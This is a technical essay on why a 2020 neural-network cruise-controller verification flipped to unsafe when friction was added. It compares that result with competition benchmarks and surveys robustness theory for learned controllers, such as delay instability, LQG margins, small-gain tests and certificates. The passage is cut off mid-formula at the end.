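Other tools have since proved a very similar system safe with the friction term included. The cruise-control benchmark that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed in 2019 has the same car equations, μ, safe-distance rule and five-second limit as the 2020 experiment. Its network is also the same size, although the 2020 paper doesn't say whether it used that network or a new one.

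In 2019, NNV proved the benchmark's five-layer network safe in an average of 305 seconds. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools that verified the benchmark in that year's competition, including NNV, which took 26.8 seconds. NNV didn't compete in 2026, when all four entrants verified the benchmark again. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax took 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach 0.49, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The immrax result is for a network that updates its command continuously.

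At first sight, this looks like a contradiction. NNV found the controller unsafe with friction in 2020, but it and four other tools have found a controller of the same shape safe with the same friction. The starting conditions, however, are very different:

| | 2020 experiment | Competition benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's command | −5 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| Starting gap | 59–62 m | 79–100 m |
| Ego car's starting speed | 30–30.5 m/s | 30–30.2 m/s |
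| Lead car's starting speed | 24–30 m/s | 32–32.2 m/s |
| Smallest starting margin | 6.3 m | 26.7 m |

The margins in the last row are the smallest gap minus the gap required at the ego car's highest speed. For the 2020 experiment, the required gap is 10 + 1.4 × 30.5 = 52.7 m, so the smallest gap of 59 m leaves a margin of 6.3 m. For the benchmark, the required gap is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m, so the smallest gap of 79 m leaves a margin of 26.7 m.

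The two tests share no starting states, so the same network could pass one and fail the other. In the benchmark, the lead car brakes less than half as hard as in the other test, and the ego car has about 20 m more to spare. The lead car is also faster than the ego car when the braking starts, so the gap is still growing.

The benchmark barely requires the ego car to react. If the ego car holds its speed for the full five seconds from the hardest start, the lead car's higher speed adds 9 m to the margin and its braking removes 20.5 m, leaving about 15 m. The ego car would need a steady acceleration command of roughly 0.9 m/s² to break the rule. In the 2020 experiment, an ego car that held its speed would break the rule within about 2.4 seconds even from the easiest start in the table, and within 0.9 seconds from the hardest.

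So the benchmark proofs provide very little evidence about how the network brakes in an emergency. They mostly establish that it doesn't accelerate towards a car that is slowing down. This isn't a fault in the competition, which is meant to show what verification tools can do, but the results aren't evidence that the 2020 problem has gone away.

The continuous updates in immrax did not change the cruise-control verdict, but two other benchmarks in the competition show that a change to the model can matter when a system has a smaller safety margin. On a pendulum benchmark, where the other tools hold each command for only 0.05 s, immrax found a violation in 2026 and the three others proved that there was none. The tools split the same way on a benchmark about controlling the orientation of a rotating body. Neither verdict was wrong, because the tools analysed different versions of the system.

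### Attempts to check the 2020 verdicts

The 2025 and 2026 competition reports do not replicate, correct or explain the 2020 verdicts. The table is the same in the April 2020 preprint and the published paper, although Tran and colleagues revised some of their results on aircraft collision avoidance in between.

Others can check the work. The source code is public, the paper cites an archived copy on CodeOcean, where visitors can rerun deposited code, and the preprint links to instructions for reproducing the results. A rerun that saved the counterexamples would show how many starts fail with friction and by how much. Recording the network's commands would also show whether it brakes harder than 3.8 m/s² and whether it does so on both models.

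A check with a different tool would be more informative than rerunning the same program, because a rerun would not expose an error in the program. JuliaReach has published a short script for the competition benchmark, and anyone could replace the lead car's command and the starting ranges near the top with the 2020 values. However, the script loads the competition's network, so the result would apply to the 2020 controller only if the two networks are the same.

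## How large the friction term is and what it can explain

The friction term's direct effect on the two cars could not have turned three safe speed bands into unsafe ones, because it is small and slightly increases the safety margin. The car equations are simple enough to check this by hand.

### An error in the command

Rearranging the third car equation puts the friction term next to the command:

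g′ = −2g + 2(a − μv²/2)

Friction therefore has exactly the same effect as lowering the car's acceleration command by μv²/2. With μ = 0.0001 and a speed of 30 m/s, the reduction is 0.0001 × 900 / 2 = 0.045 m/s². This is 0.9% of the lead car's braking command of 5 m/s², and about the effect of driving up a 0.5% slope.

Verification researchers sometimes introduce much larger errors on purpose. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model*, Xiang and Shao (2023) replaced a cruise controller that had five layers of 20 neurons with one that had two layers of five. This cut the computing time from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds. They calculated that the two networks' commands could differ by up to 1.02 m/s², about 23 times the error from the friction term.

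A small error can still add up over five seconds. Suppose the controller issues the same commands with and without friction, and treat the error as a constant d. After t seconds, the car has lost

- acceleration: d(1 − e^(−2t))
- speed: d(t − 1/2 + e^(−2t)/2)
- distance: d(t²/2 − t/2 + 1/4 − e^(−2t)/4)

Each line is the integral of the one above it. At five seconds the exponentials are almost zero, which leaves 4.5d for speed and (12.5 − 2.5 + 0.25)d = 10.25d for distance. With d = 0.045 m/s², the car is 0.20 m/s slower and 0.46 m further back than it would have been without friction.

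These figures are for a car at a constant 30 m/s. A braking car loses less, because the friction term is proportional to the square of the speed. An ego car that holds its starting speed of 30.5 m/s loses about 3% more.

### Friction widens the margin

Friction slows both cars. When the lead car loses distance, the gap shrinks, and when the ego car loses distance, the gap grows. The ego car also loses speed, which reduces the gap it needs by 1.4 m for every 1 m/s. The safety margin therefore changes by

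(distance the ego car loses) − (distance the lead car loses) + 1.4 s × (speed the ego car loses)

In the 2020 experiment, the ego car starts at least as fast as the lead car, which then brakes hard. While the ego car is faster, friction reduces the distance it travels more than it reduces the lead car's, so the margin grows. If the ego car brakes hard enough to become slower than the lead car, the gap is already widening.

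The benefit is small. Even if the lead car lost nothing and the ego car lost the full 0.46 m and 0.20 m/s, the margin would grow by only about 0.75 m. For a more realistic figure, take the hardest start in the top band, with the ego car at 30.5 m/s and the lead car at 29 m/s, and let the ego car brake with a steady command of 3.2 m/s², roughly the least that keeps the rule. Adding up the friction along both motions gives these losses after five seconds:

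| | Distance lost | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car | 0.38 m | 0.14 m/s |
| Lead car | 0.29 m | 0.10 m/s |

The margin grows by 0.38 − 0.29 + 1.4 × 0.14, or about 0.28 m.

This result depends on both cars having the same μ, as they do in the benchmark. If only the lead car had friction, the margin would shrink by at most about 0.3 m.

### What could have changed the verdicts

Without friction, NNV proved the controller safe for lead cars starting as slow as 27 m/s. With friction, it found a violation for a lead car starting between 29 and 30 m/s. If the ego car's commands stay the same, a lead car that starts 2 m/s faster adds 10 m to the margin over five seconds. The controller therefore failed an easier test with friction, even though the cars' direct response to friction slightly helps it.

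The direct effect of friction therefore can't explain the new verdicts. Either the network issued different commands because its inputs had changed slightly, or the two analyses differed in something other than friction.

Friction does change the network's inputs. In the example above, if the commands stayed the same, friction would make the ego car 0.14 m/s slower after five seconds, the gap 0.08 m longer and the closing speed 0.04 m/s lower. Each change makes the situation look a little safer, so a sensible controller would brake slightly less.

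Reducing the braking command by 0.1 m/s² for the full five seconds shrinks the margin by about 1.7 m, so a reduction of only 0.017 m/s² cancels the 0.28 m that friction added. Whether the controller then breaks the rule depends on how much margin it had without friction. Tran and colleagues plot the actual and required gaps for the top band but do not report the smallest margin. If the controller had 1 m to spare without friction, braking would have to weaken by about 0.08 m/s² to break the rule, compared with about 0.6 m/s² if it had 10 m.

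The second figure is hard to believe for a well-behaved controller, because the network would have to change its command by more than 4 m/s² for each 1 m/s change in the ego car's speed. As soon as it braked less, the ego car would also be faster and closer to the lead car than before, which should make it brake harder again. But the calculation doesn't rule this out, because a ReLU network's output is continuous but can be very steep in places.

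A milder reaction could also cause a violation. If the network exactly compensates for the friction on the ego car, that car moves as it did in the friction-free model. The lead car still loses about 0.3 m to friction, so the margin shrinks by that amount. This would cause a violation only if the friction-free margin had been smaller than that.

There is some reason to think the margins were this thin. Sasaki and colleagues say the competition's cruise controller uses model predictive control to compute optimal commands within limits on distance, speed and acceleration. If the controller's objective penalises braking, it would tend to leave little more space than the limit requires, and it might finish close to the limit in every band. A small disturbance could then push all three safe bands over the limit, which would account for the odd pattern in the 2020 table.

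But the network probably only approximates an MPC, so this explanation works only if its errors happened to leave it slightly on the safe side of the limit in all three bands. The SAFE verdicts also came from NNV's approximate method, which enlarges the sets of states. The enlarged sets still satisfied the rule, so the true margins were at least as large as the ones NNV calculated.

### Differences between the two analyses

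When Tran and colleagues added friction, they also switched from discrete steps to continuous time. Sidrane and colleagues warn that a continuous system and its discretised version are "fundamentally different, and not directly comparable".

This seems too strong for the 2020 models. The conversion that Tran and colleagues describe is exact at every step, and the margin can dip by only about 2 cm between steps. The change to continuous time could alter a verdict by itself only if the margin was smaller than about 2 cm.

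The warning applies better to cruder conversions. For discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on uses forward Euler integration, which assumes that every rate of change stays constant during a step. Over five seconds, with steps of 0.1 s, this method multiplies the braking rate by 10 instead of 10.25 to get the distance lost. A lead car braking at 5 m/s² then loses 50 m instead of 51.25 m, and an ego car braking at 3.2 m/s² loses 32 m instead of 32.8 m. The calculated margin is therefore 0.45 m too large, which is more than the entire direct effect of friction. Tran and colleagues used the exact conversion, so their results shouldn't contain this error if the code matches the paper.

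The remaining possibility is a difference in the code. NNV used its own star sets for the friction-free cars and CORA for the cars with friction, so the two columns of verdicts come from partly separate programs. A different starting range in one program, or network inputs in a different order, could change every verdict in a column. Nobody has published evidence of such a mistake. The hand calculation only makes it worth checking, because the obvious physical explanation has the wrong sign.

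### How to find the cause

Testing a single counterexample from the top band would greatly narrow down the cause. Someone could run the network on the friction-free model from the same starting state, record its commands, and replay them on the model with friction. By the calculation above, the replayed run should end with a slightly larger margin than the friction-free run. If it does, and the network still breaks the rule when it controls the model with friction directly, the cause is its response to the changed inputs. If the replayed run also breaks the rule, the cause is in the models or the code.

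The size of the violation also matters. A shortfall of 5 cm would suggest that the controller had almost no margin to begin with, while 5 m would point to a very steep network or a mistake.

The other useful test is to raise μ gradually from 0 to 0.0001 in one continuous-time model and record the smallest margin at each value. There are three outcomes to look for:

- If the top band already fails at μ = 0, friction is not the cause.
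- If the margin drifts steadily down through zero, the controller was close to the limit, and friction was enough to push it over.
- If the margin collapses at some value of μ, the trajectory has probably entered a region where the network's output is steep.

The materials for this are public. JuliaReach's script for the competition benchmark uses a single friction constant for both cars, so changing it takes one edit. VeriVITAL's NNV tutorial includes a trained controller and a plant function with friction.

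The tutorial describes a network with three inputs, starting with the distance to the lead car, while JuliaReach's script feeds its network five, starting with the set speed and the time gap. Anyone combining the two would need to check the inputs first.

### Air drag and rolling resistance

The 2020 result is easy to misread as being about tyre grip, because drivers usually associate "friction" with slippery roads and engineers also use μ for the grip between tyre and road. If the benchmark's μ = 0.0001 were a grip coefficient, a car braking from 30 m/s would need about 460 km to stop.

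The benchmark's term represents air drag, and it is too small for an ordinary car. Berger and Rauert, in *Funnel cruise control*, calculate the force of the air as

½ × air density × drag coefficient × frontal area × v²

A control textbook gives typical values of 1.3 kg/m³ for air density, 0.32 for the drag coefficient, 2.4 m² for frontal area and 1,300 kg for mass. With these values, the drag force at 30 m/s is 449 N, which decelerates the car at 0.35 m/s². That is 7.7 times the benchmark's value.

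Rolling resistance comes mostly from the tyres deforming as they turn. In the same model it equals the car's weight times a coefficient of 0.01, which slows the car by 0.10 m/s² at any speed. It shortens the distance both cars travel by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. Because it slows the ego car, it reduces the required gap by up to 0.7 m over five seconds.

Realistic resistance would therefore have a larger direct effect than the benchmark's friction term, but in the same direction. With 7.7 times as much drag, the margin in the earlier example would grow by roughly 2 m instead of 0.28 m. In a real car, a lower-level controller may cancel part of this effect by adjusting the throttle or brakes until the car reaches the commanded acceleration.

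The size of the friction term varies among papers that use the same cruise-control equations. Sidrane and colleagues keep μ = 0.0001 but write the term as 2μv², which doubles it. Xiang and Shao set μ to 0.001, as do Xiang, Tran and colleagues in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020).

| Source of resistance | Deceleration at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| 2020 experiment, μ = 0.0001 | 0.045 m/s² |
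| Sidrane and colleagues, doubled term | 0.09 m/s² |
| Rolling resistance of an ordinary car | 0.10 m/s² |
| Air drag of an ordinary car | 0.35 m/s² |
| Xiang and colleagues and Xiang and Shao, μ = 0.001 | 0.45 m/s² |

The largest value in the table is also the most realistic, since an ordinary car's air drag and rolling resistance add up to 0.44 m/s² at 30 m/s.

Xiang and colleagues used this larger term and proved a cruise controller safe for five seconds. Their network was different, with two layers of 20 neurons and a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, and it updated its command every 0.2 s. So a friction term ten times as large doesn't make every learned cruise controller unsafe.

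The test was easy, though. The lead car braked at only 2 m/s², and the ego car started with at least 30.7 m of margin. If the ego car had held its speed, it would still have had about 9 m left at the end, ignoring friction.

### Tyre grip

With tyre grip, the danger comes from having less friction. Grip limits how hard a car can brake, whatever the controller commands. The shortest distance in which a car can stop, not counting any delay before the brakes act, is

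v² / (2 × grip coefficient × 9.81 m/s²)

If the friction coefficient is roughly 0.8 on a dry road and 0.5 on a wet one, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop in the dry and 92 m in the wet. The extra 35 m is far more than any of the distances that air drag adds or removes in five seconds.

Berger and Rauert's controller illustrates the difference between the two kinds of friction. It increases the braking force more and more steeply as the car approaches the edge of the permitted distance. They proved that it always keeps the safe distance, although it has no information about the car's mass, air drag, rolling resistance or the slope of the road.

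A controller can correct for unmodelled drag, but the tyres limit how hard it can brake. The proof doesn't allow for a fixed limit on braking force. Berger and Rauert acknowledge that real cars have such limits and that the safe distance may be violated while the controller commands more force than the car can produce.

In the 2020 scenario, the hardest start in the top band requires braking of about 3.2 m/s², which takes a grip coefficient of at least 0.33. The bottom band requires 4.7 m/s² and a coefficient of 0.48. The lead car needs 0.51 to brake at 5 m/s², so if the whole road were too slippery for the ego car, the lead car couldn't brake that hard either. The danger arises when the lead car has better tyres, or brakes on dry road while the ego car is on a wet patch.

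Neither version of the 2020 model, even the one with friction, can represent a slippery road, because both cars respond to any braking command as if their tyres had unlimited grip.

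## When a small model error changes a safety verdict

Whether a model error counts as small depends on the safety margin and on how the control loop responds to the error. If an error as large as the friction term, 0.045 m/s², weakened the ego car's braking for five seconds and the controller didn't react, the margin would shrink by about 0.74 m. A controller that does react can reduce or amplify this loss.

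### Continuity and the Gronwall bound

Over a limited time, a small enough error can't make a safe controller unsafe. Within each 0.1 s control period, a slight change in μ changes the car's motion only slightly. The network then receives slightly different inputs and issues a slightly different command, because its output is continuous and has bounded slope. The differences may grow over 50 periods, but they approach zero as the change in μ approaches zero. So if the smallest margin over all starting states is positive at μ = 0, it stays positive up to some value of μ above zero.

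This argument doesn't work for a controller that switches abruptly between two formulas, such as one for speed and one for spacing. A millimetre's difference in the gap could determine which formula applies.

Continuity also doesn't determine the value of μ at which the margin reaches zero. If friction was the only difference between the two analyses in 2020, that value was below 0.0001 in all three speed bands that were safe without friction.

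The Gronwall inequality puts a number on the deviation. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' rates of change in the same state, and let L limit how quickly the equations can drive two nearby states apart. The deviation between two trajectories then grows at a rate of at most

L × (deviation) + δ

The first part comes from the deviation that already exists, and the second from the error that the wrong model keeps adding. Howard (2025), in *The Gronwall Inequality*, gives a short proof of a general version, and the Lean community has a similar result in its library of computer-checked proofs. If both trajectories start from the same state, then after t seconds

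deviation ≤ (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

For the ego car with a fixed series of commands, L is 2 if "deviation" means the largest of the differences in position, speed and acceleration. At 30 m/s, δ is 0.0001 × 900 = 0.09 m/s³. After five seconds, the bound is 0.045 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 990. The bound therefore limits the car's distance from its predicted position to about 990 m, although the car travels only 150 m in that time and the true deviation is under half a metre.

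The bound is so loose because L measures how strongly the equations react to a difference, but not whether the difference then grows or shrinks. The car's half-second lag makes differences in acceleration die away at a rate of 2 per second, but in the bound they grow at that rate. The bound would guarantee a deviation below 1 m only if μ were about 0.0000001, a thousandth of the benchmark's value.

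Including the controller makes the bound worse. Suppose the network updates continuously and changes its command by up to 1 m/s² when the car's position and speed each change by one unit. L then rises to 4, and the bound to almost 11,000 km.

A useful bound must account for damping. If differences shrink at a rate c while the model error adds δ, the deviation never exceeds δ/c, however long the drive lasts. For the car's acceleration, this gives 0.09/2 = 0.045 m/s², which is the correct value.

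### Kinds of mismatch

Model errors differ in how well feedback can deal with them:

| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Passengers add 300 kg to a 1,300 kg car, so the same force produces 19% less acceleration | Corrects most of it |
| Missing dynamics | The brakes respond 0.2 s later than in the model | Can amplify it |
| Outside disturbance | A hill or a headwind | Corrects slow changes, can amplify fast ones |
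| Sensor error | The radar reads 2 m too far | Holds the car 2 m too close |

Drag is a good example of an error that feedback corrects. Without feedback, a constant acceleration error of 0.045 m/s² would put the car about 80 m behind its predicted position after a minute. If a stable controller adds 0.2 m/s² of acceleration for every metre of spare gap, the car settles only 0.045/0.2 = 0.23 m further back than it would without drag.

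The effect of an error also depends on where it enters the equations. In the car model that Berger and Rauert use, the slope of the road, air drag, rolling resistance and a general disturbance (for potholes, say) all appear in the same equation as the force the controller commands. The controller can therefore cancel an extra 400 N of drag by commanding 400 N more force, which helps explain how it can work without being given the drag.

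An error is harder to correct when it enters somewhere the controller can't directly affect, such as the lead car's braking. If the lead car brakes harder than the model allows, the controller can only respond to the shrinking gap, and the ego car's lag delays that response.

Berger and Rauert's proof also assumes that the controller sets the force directly, so it doesn't cover the time a real engine or brake takes to produce that force. The controller's steep reactions near the edge of the permitted distance help it overcome unknown drag, but they are also where a delay is most likely to cause instability.

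### How a delay makes a stable loop unstable

Let x be the difference between a car's speed and its set speed. A controller commands an acceleration of −kx, so the car slows down when it is going too fast and speeds up when it is going too slow. If the command takes effect at once, x′ = −kx, so x decays to zero for any positive k, and a larger k only makes it decay faster.

With a delay of τ seconds, the car responds to an old speed difference:

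x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

This loop is stable only while kτ is below π/2 (about 1.57). At the limit, the speed oscillates forever as a sine wave. Each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so the controller is still braking when the car has slowed to its set speed. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) derives the limit with elementary algebra and two graphs.

For k = 3, the controller is stable only if the delay is below 0.52 s. With a delay of 0.4 s, each swing is about 56% smaller than the last and the car settles, but with 0.6 s, each swing is about 46% larger. An engineer who left the delay out of the model would find the controller stable in both cases and see no reason to avoid an even larger k.

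This sharp limit is consistent with continuity, which concerns a fixed length of time. In the equation with a 0.6 s delay, the swings slightly more than double in five seconds but grow by a factor of about 17,000 in a minute, though a real car would reach the limits of its engine and brakes first. A five-second safety analysis could therefore miss a serious instability.

Delayed feedback can amplify a disturbance even when the loop is stable. With k = 3 and a delay of 0.4 s, feedback reduces the effect of a headwind that rises and falls about once a minute to 3% of its size without control. If the wind rises and falls every 1.7 s, feedback makes the effect nearly five times as large, because the corrections arrive late enough to add to the next gust.

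The benchmark car has no delay, so a simple speed controller that updates continuously would be stable for every positive gain k. Adding the Prius's 0.2 s delay makes the loop unstable when k exceeds about 5.3. The friction term has no comparable effect on stability, so the missing delay may well be the more important omission for a controller whose output changes sharply with small changes in its input.

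### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

In the 1970s, control engineers had good reason to think that optimal controllers would tolerate model errors. One such controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. Safonov and Athans had proved that, when it measures every state of the plant, it stays stable even if the plant responds only half as strongly as the model predicts. It also tolerates a phase lag of 60°, a sixth of a cycle.

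Engineers can rarely measure every state, so they add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing states from noisy measurements and a plant model. The combination is called an LQG controller, and it is also optimal if the model is correct.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked whether the guarantee survives this addition. The abstract consists of three words: "There are none."

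The proof is a counterexample with only two states. Doyle multiplied the controller's command by a factor m, which is 1 in the model, and gave the filter only that nominal value. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df),  d = 2 + √(4 + σ),  f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on accuracy, and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances. When q and σ are both 1, the loop becomes unstable if the plant responds 5.6% more strongly than expected. When both are 1,000, 0.09% is enough. No fixed percentage is safe for every LQG controller, because larger weights can always make the margin smaller.

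Designers had often raised q or σ as an informal way to make a controller less sensitive to errors, but in this example doing so reduces the margin. Doyle added that the problem can also occur in plants that are stable without control.

The result means that a controller that is optimal for a model isn't guaranteed to work on a slightly different plant, so designers have to check each controller's margin. It doesn't mean that optimal controllers are usually fragile. Designers also have to check a network that imitates an optimal controller, because if the original has a thin margin, a close copy is likely to have one too.

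### Adaptive controllers and slow drift

A controller can also deal with an uncertain plant by adjusting its own settings while it runs. By 1980, researchers had proved several of these adaptive controllers stable. The proofs assumed, among other things, an upper limit on the number of states in the plant.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the plant has more states than the designer assumed. In their main example, the designer models a simple lag with a time constant of one second but leaves out two fast, well-damped states, which add only about 0.13 s of lag for slow signals.

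The controller is stable on the full plant when its settings are frozen at their starting values, but it can fail in two ways once it adapts.

In the first simulation, the controller had to follow a signal oscillating at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the fast states help delay the response by half a cycle, so each correction pushes the wrong way. The loop became unstable within 20 seconds. When Rohrs and colleagues lowered the frequency to 8 radians per second, the loop remained stable in simulation, even though the signal was slightly larger.

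The second kind of failure is slower. The controller changes its settings at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by a measured signal. If a disturbance makes both oscillate at the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average, just as sin² averages one half, so the settings drift steadily in one direction. In one run, the output appeared to have settled while a setting kept drifting, and the loop eventually became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect but took much longer.

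In these simulations, a smaller disturbance only postponed the failure, so a short test could easily miss it. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so with a disturbance a tenth as large, the system takes a hundred times as long to become unstable.

Researchers disagreed from the start about how much this counted against adaptive control. In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The 1985 version allows their use where a backup controller or another safeguard can guarantee stability.

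Karl Johan Åström replied in the same issue that the infinite-gain argument was incomplete. A constant reference signal can determine only one setting, but the controller was adjusting two, so the settings could drift together along a curve. His advice was "don't fit a model to bad data", and he recommended adding a suitable low-frequency signal or switching the adaptation off when the data are uninformative.

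Later work supports the view that the flaw was in the particular algorithms. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that a projection algorithm, which keeps the settings within fixed limits, also keeps every signal in the loop bounded. Their result covers a class of plants that includes the 1985 example.

The network in the 2020 cruise-control experiment has fixed weights, so this kind of drift can't explain its failures. Such drift could affect a network that keeps learning while driving.

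### Margins and the small-gain theorem

Robust control is the branch of control theory for designing controllers that work across a set of possible plants. Its simplest measures are the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is how much more strongly or weakly the plant can respond before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra phase lag the loop can tolerate.

In the delay example with k = 3 and τ = 0.4 s, the loop would become unstable if k rose to 3.93, an upper gain margin of 31%, or if the delay rose by 0.12 s. An engineer can compare these margins with measurements of a car without knowing the exact cause of every error.

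Aviation regulators in the United States use gain and phase margins in their requirements. But Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, point out that a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when gain and phase both change slightly at once. They instead use a disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes. With a symmetric disk margin of 2/3, for example, the loop stays stable if the plant responds anywhere from half to twice as strongly as predicted, and the margin also covers a range of phase shifts.

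The small-gain theorem can show that a loop is stable even when the form of the model error is unknown. The engineer separates the loop into a known part and an error, then finds the gain of each, the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. If the product of the two gains is below 1, a disturbance weakens each time it goes round the loop, so the loop is stable.

For the delayed speed controller, the equation can be rearranged as

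x′(t) = −k x(t) + k [x(t) − x(t − τ)]

The first term is the loop without the delay, and the bracket is the error. This error is the change in x over the last τ seconds, so its gain relative to x′ is at most τ. The known part maps this error back to x′ with a gain of at most k, so the theorem guarantees stability if kτ is below 1.

The true limit is 1.57. For k = 3, the theorem guarantees stability only up to a delay of 0.33 s, so it can't certify the 0.4 s delay, although the loop is stable. The theorem doesn't use the error's timing or sign, so it works for errors of unknown form but is conservative. It is still far more useful here than the Gronwall bound, because it partly accounts for the damping in the loop.

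None of these margins guarantees that the car obeys the safe-distance rule. A stable loop eventually settles, but the car may follow too closely before it does. A proof of safety must also bound the size of the deviation.

### Extending the tools to neural networks

Gain and phase margins come from the theory of linear loops. Doubling the input to a linear controller doubles its command, so a single frequency response describes it completely. A ReLU network has different slopes in different regions, so its response can depend on the car's speed, the gap and the size of the disturbance.

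Margins calculated separately in each region don't cover a trajectory that crosses between regions. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a loop with a neural-network controller is stable is in general NP-hard, even if the network has only one neuron. Stability can still be proved for particular networks, but every known general method fails or takes a long time in some cases.

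Engineers can still measure a network's frequency response directly. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) tested networks that imitate the commercial controller of a levitating platform. The tests disturbed one axis at a time with oscillations of 0.5 mm or 0.5°, at frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz. The networks closely reproduced the original controller's response but were slightly less robust overall. These measurements come from real hardware, but they don't establish how the networks would respond to larger disturbances, because the networks are nonlinear.

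To prove something about every disturbance in a set, researchers replace the network with inequalities. If a ReLU receives v and outputs w, then

w(v − w) ≥ 0

because w is either 0 or equal to v. Inequalities of the same type can describe a delay, a limit on braking force or dynamics missing from the model. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) combines them in this way. A computer then searches for a function, similar to the energy of a physical system, that decreases along every trajectory the inequalities allow. If it finds one, the loop is stable for all the errors they describe.

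The inequalities also allow functions other than the ReLU, such as w = v/2, so the search may fail for a stable loop. Junnarkar and colleagues used the method during training in 2024. Each training step raises the reward, and then, if necessary, a correction step moves the network back to one with a certified disk margin. Their networks have no constant terms, which keeps the resting point of the loop in place. The cruise-control network has constant terms, so their certificate doesn't apply to it directly.

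*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) avoids that restriction by comparing pairs of trajectories instead of measuring the distance from a resting point. The paper calculates an upper bound on how much the loop magnifies a difference between two input signals. Unlike the Gronwall bound, this bound accounts for how the network and the plant affect each other.

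The friction term in the cruise controller could be treated as such a difference. An error of 0.045 m/s² over 50 control steps has a total size of 0.045 × √50 = 0.32. If the certified magnification from the command to the gap were 3, the gap could deviate by at most about 1 m. Finding out whether the actual network has a bound that low would require a calculation.

The older certificates require a lot of computation for large networks, because the size of the calculation grows with the total number of neurons. Small-gain tests require little computation, but they reduce the whole network to one number, its greatest steepness. The method of Wang and colleagues falls between the two. The size of its main calculation depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the number of layers.

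Steepness also matters in other recent results. *Neural-ESO* (2026) derives small-gain conditions in which a less steep network needs weaker stabilising feedback. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller remains stable if the error in its plant model is below a threshold. If that model is a neural network, making it larger may reduce the error but also make it steeper, which can lower the threshold, so the loop doesn't necessarily become more robust.

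Stability certificates don't prove that the car keeps its distance. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) comes closer to a safety proof by training a controller together with an invariant region, which is the kind of set needed to prove safety without a time limit. The closed-loop state stays inside the region for any model error and disturbance within stated limits.

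One method uses inequalities only for the unknown part of the plant and checks the known equations and the network directly, by dividing the region into smaller and smaller pieces. In two simulated examples, it certified regions up to 78 times as large as those certified by a method that used inequalities throughout. Much of the conservatism in the earlier certificates evidently came from the earlier method rather than from weaknesses in the controllers.

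A different approach suits networks that imitate an MPC. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts with an MPC that remains safe despite a limited error in its commands, then certifies that the network's commands differ from the MPC's by no more than that limit. Because the friction term is equivalent to a command error, the same limit could cover both friction and the network's imitation error. An MPC that tolerates errors of 0.1 m/s² could absorb the benchmark's 0.045 m/s² of friction and 0.055 m/s² of imitation error, but not the 0.35 m/s² of air drag on an ordinary car.

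## Why training in simulation leaves a controller exposed, and what training can do about it

Training in simulation raises a controller's score on the simulated car but uses no information about any other car, so there is reason to expect a learned controller to cope badly with model mismatch. Maximising the reward may leave no safety margin, the controller may reach states that never came up in training, and its behaviour may depend on an error in the simulator. Engineers also cannot determine its margins by inspecting its weights. Designed controllers share some of these weaknesses, and learned controllers have done better in some tests.

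### Rewards that use up the margin

Many reward functions give a controller no credit for keeping away from danger. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained networks to steer a small racing car along a hallway. The reward function added 10 points for each step without a crash, subtracted 100 for a crash, and subtracted points for large steering commands on the straights. It didn't include the distance to the walls, so a path one centimetre from the wall scored as well as one down the middle, or better if it needed less steering.

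The cruise-control reward that Lin and colleagues used penalises a gap that is 2 m too long as heavily as one that is 2 m too short, so the best score comes from holding exactly the target gap. If the target is also the minimum that a safety rule requires, a perfectly trained controller has no margin. The controller can also trade distance against braking. With the weights in the paper, the reward penalises a braking command of 1 m/s² as much as being 5 m away from the target gap for the same length of time.

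This problem comes from the objective, not from learning. An MPC with the same cost function targets the same gap and makes the same trade-off. An engineer can restore the margin for either controller by setting the target gap longer than the required one, which uses some extra road space.

### States that never came up in training

A learned controller also performs worse in states unlike those it was trained on. Lin and colleagues started every training run within 5 m of the target gap, then tested the network after another car had cut in and left the gap 10 to 20 m too short. Its average cost was 17.2% above that of the best possible solution, compared with 5.8% for starts like those in training. An MPC stayed within 0.1% of the best solution in both tests because it solves the problem again from the car's current state.

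The car model was exact in these tests, so the modest extra cost came only from the unfamiliar starts. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found a much more serious failure in networks trained in the driving simulator highway-env. The organisers of a verification case study had supplied the simulator and a written specification of the cars. Prebet and colleagues proved which actions avoid a collision under that specification, then used a solver to search for every situation in which the network chose any other action.

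The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow a car:

acceleration = A[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

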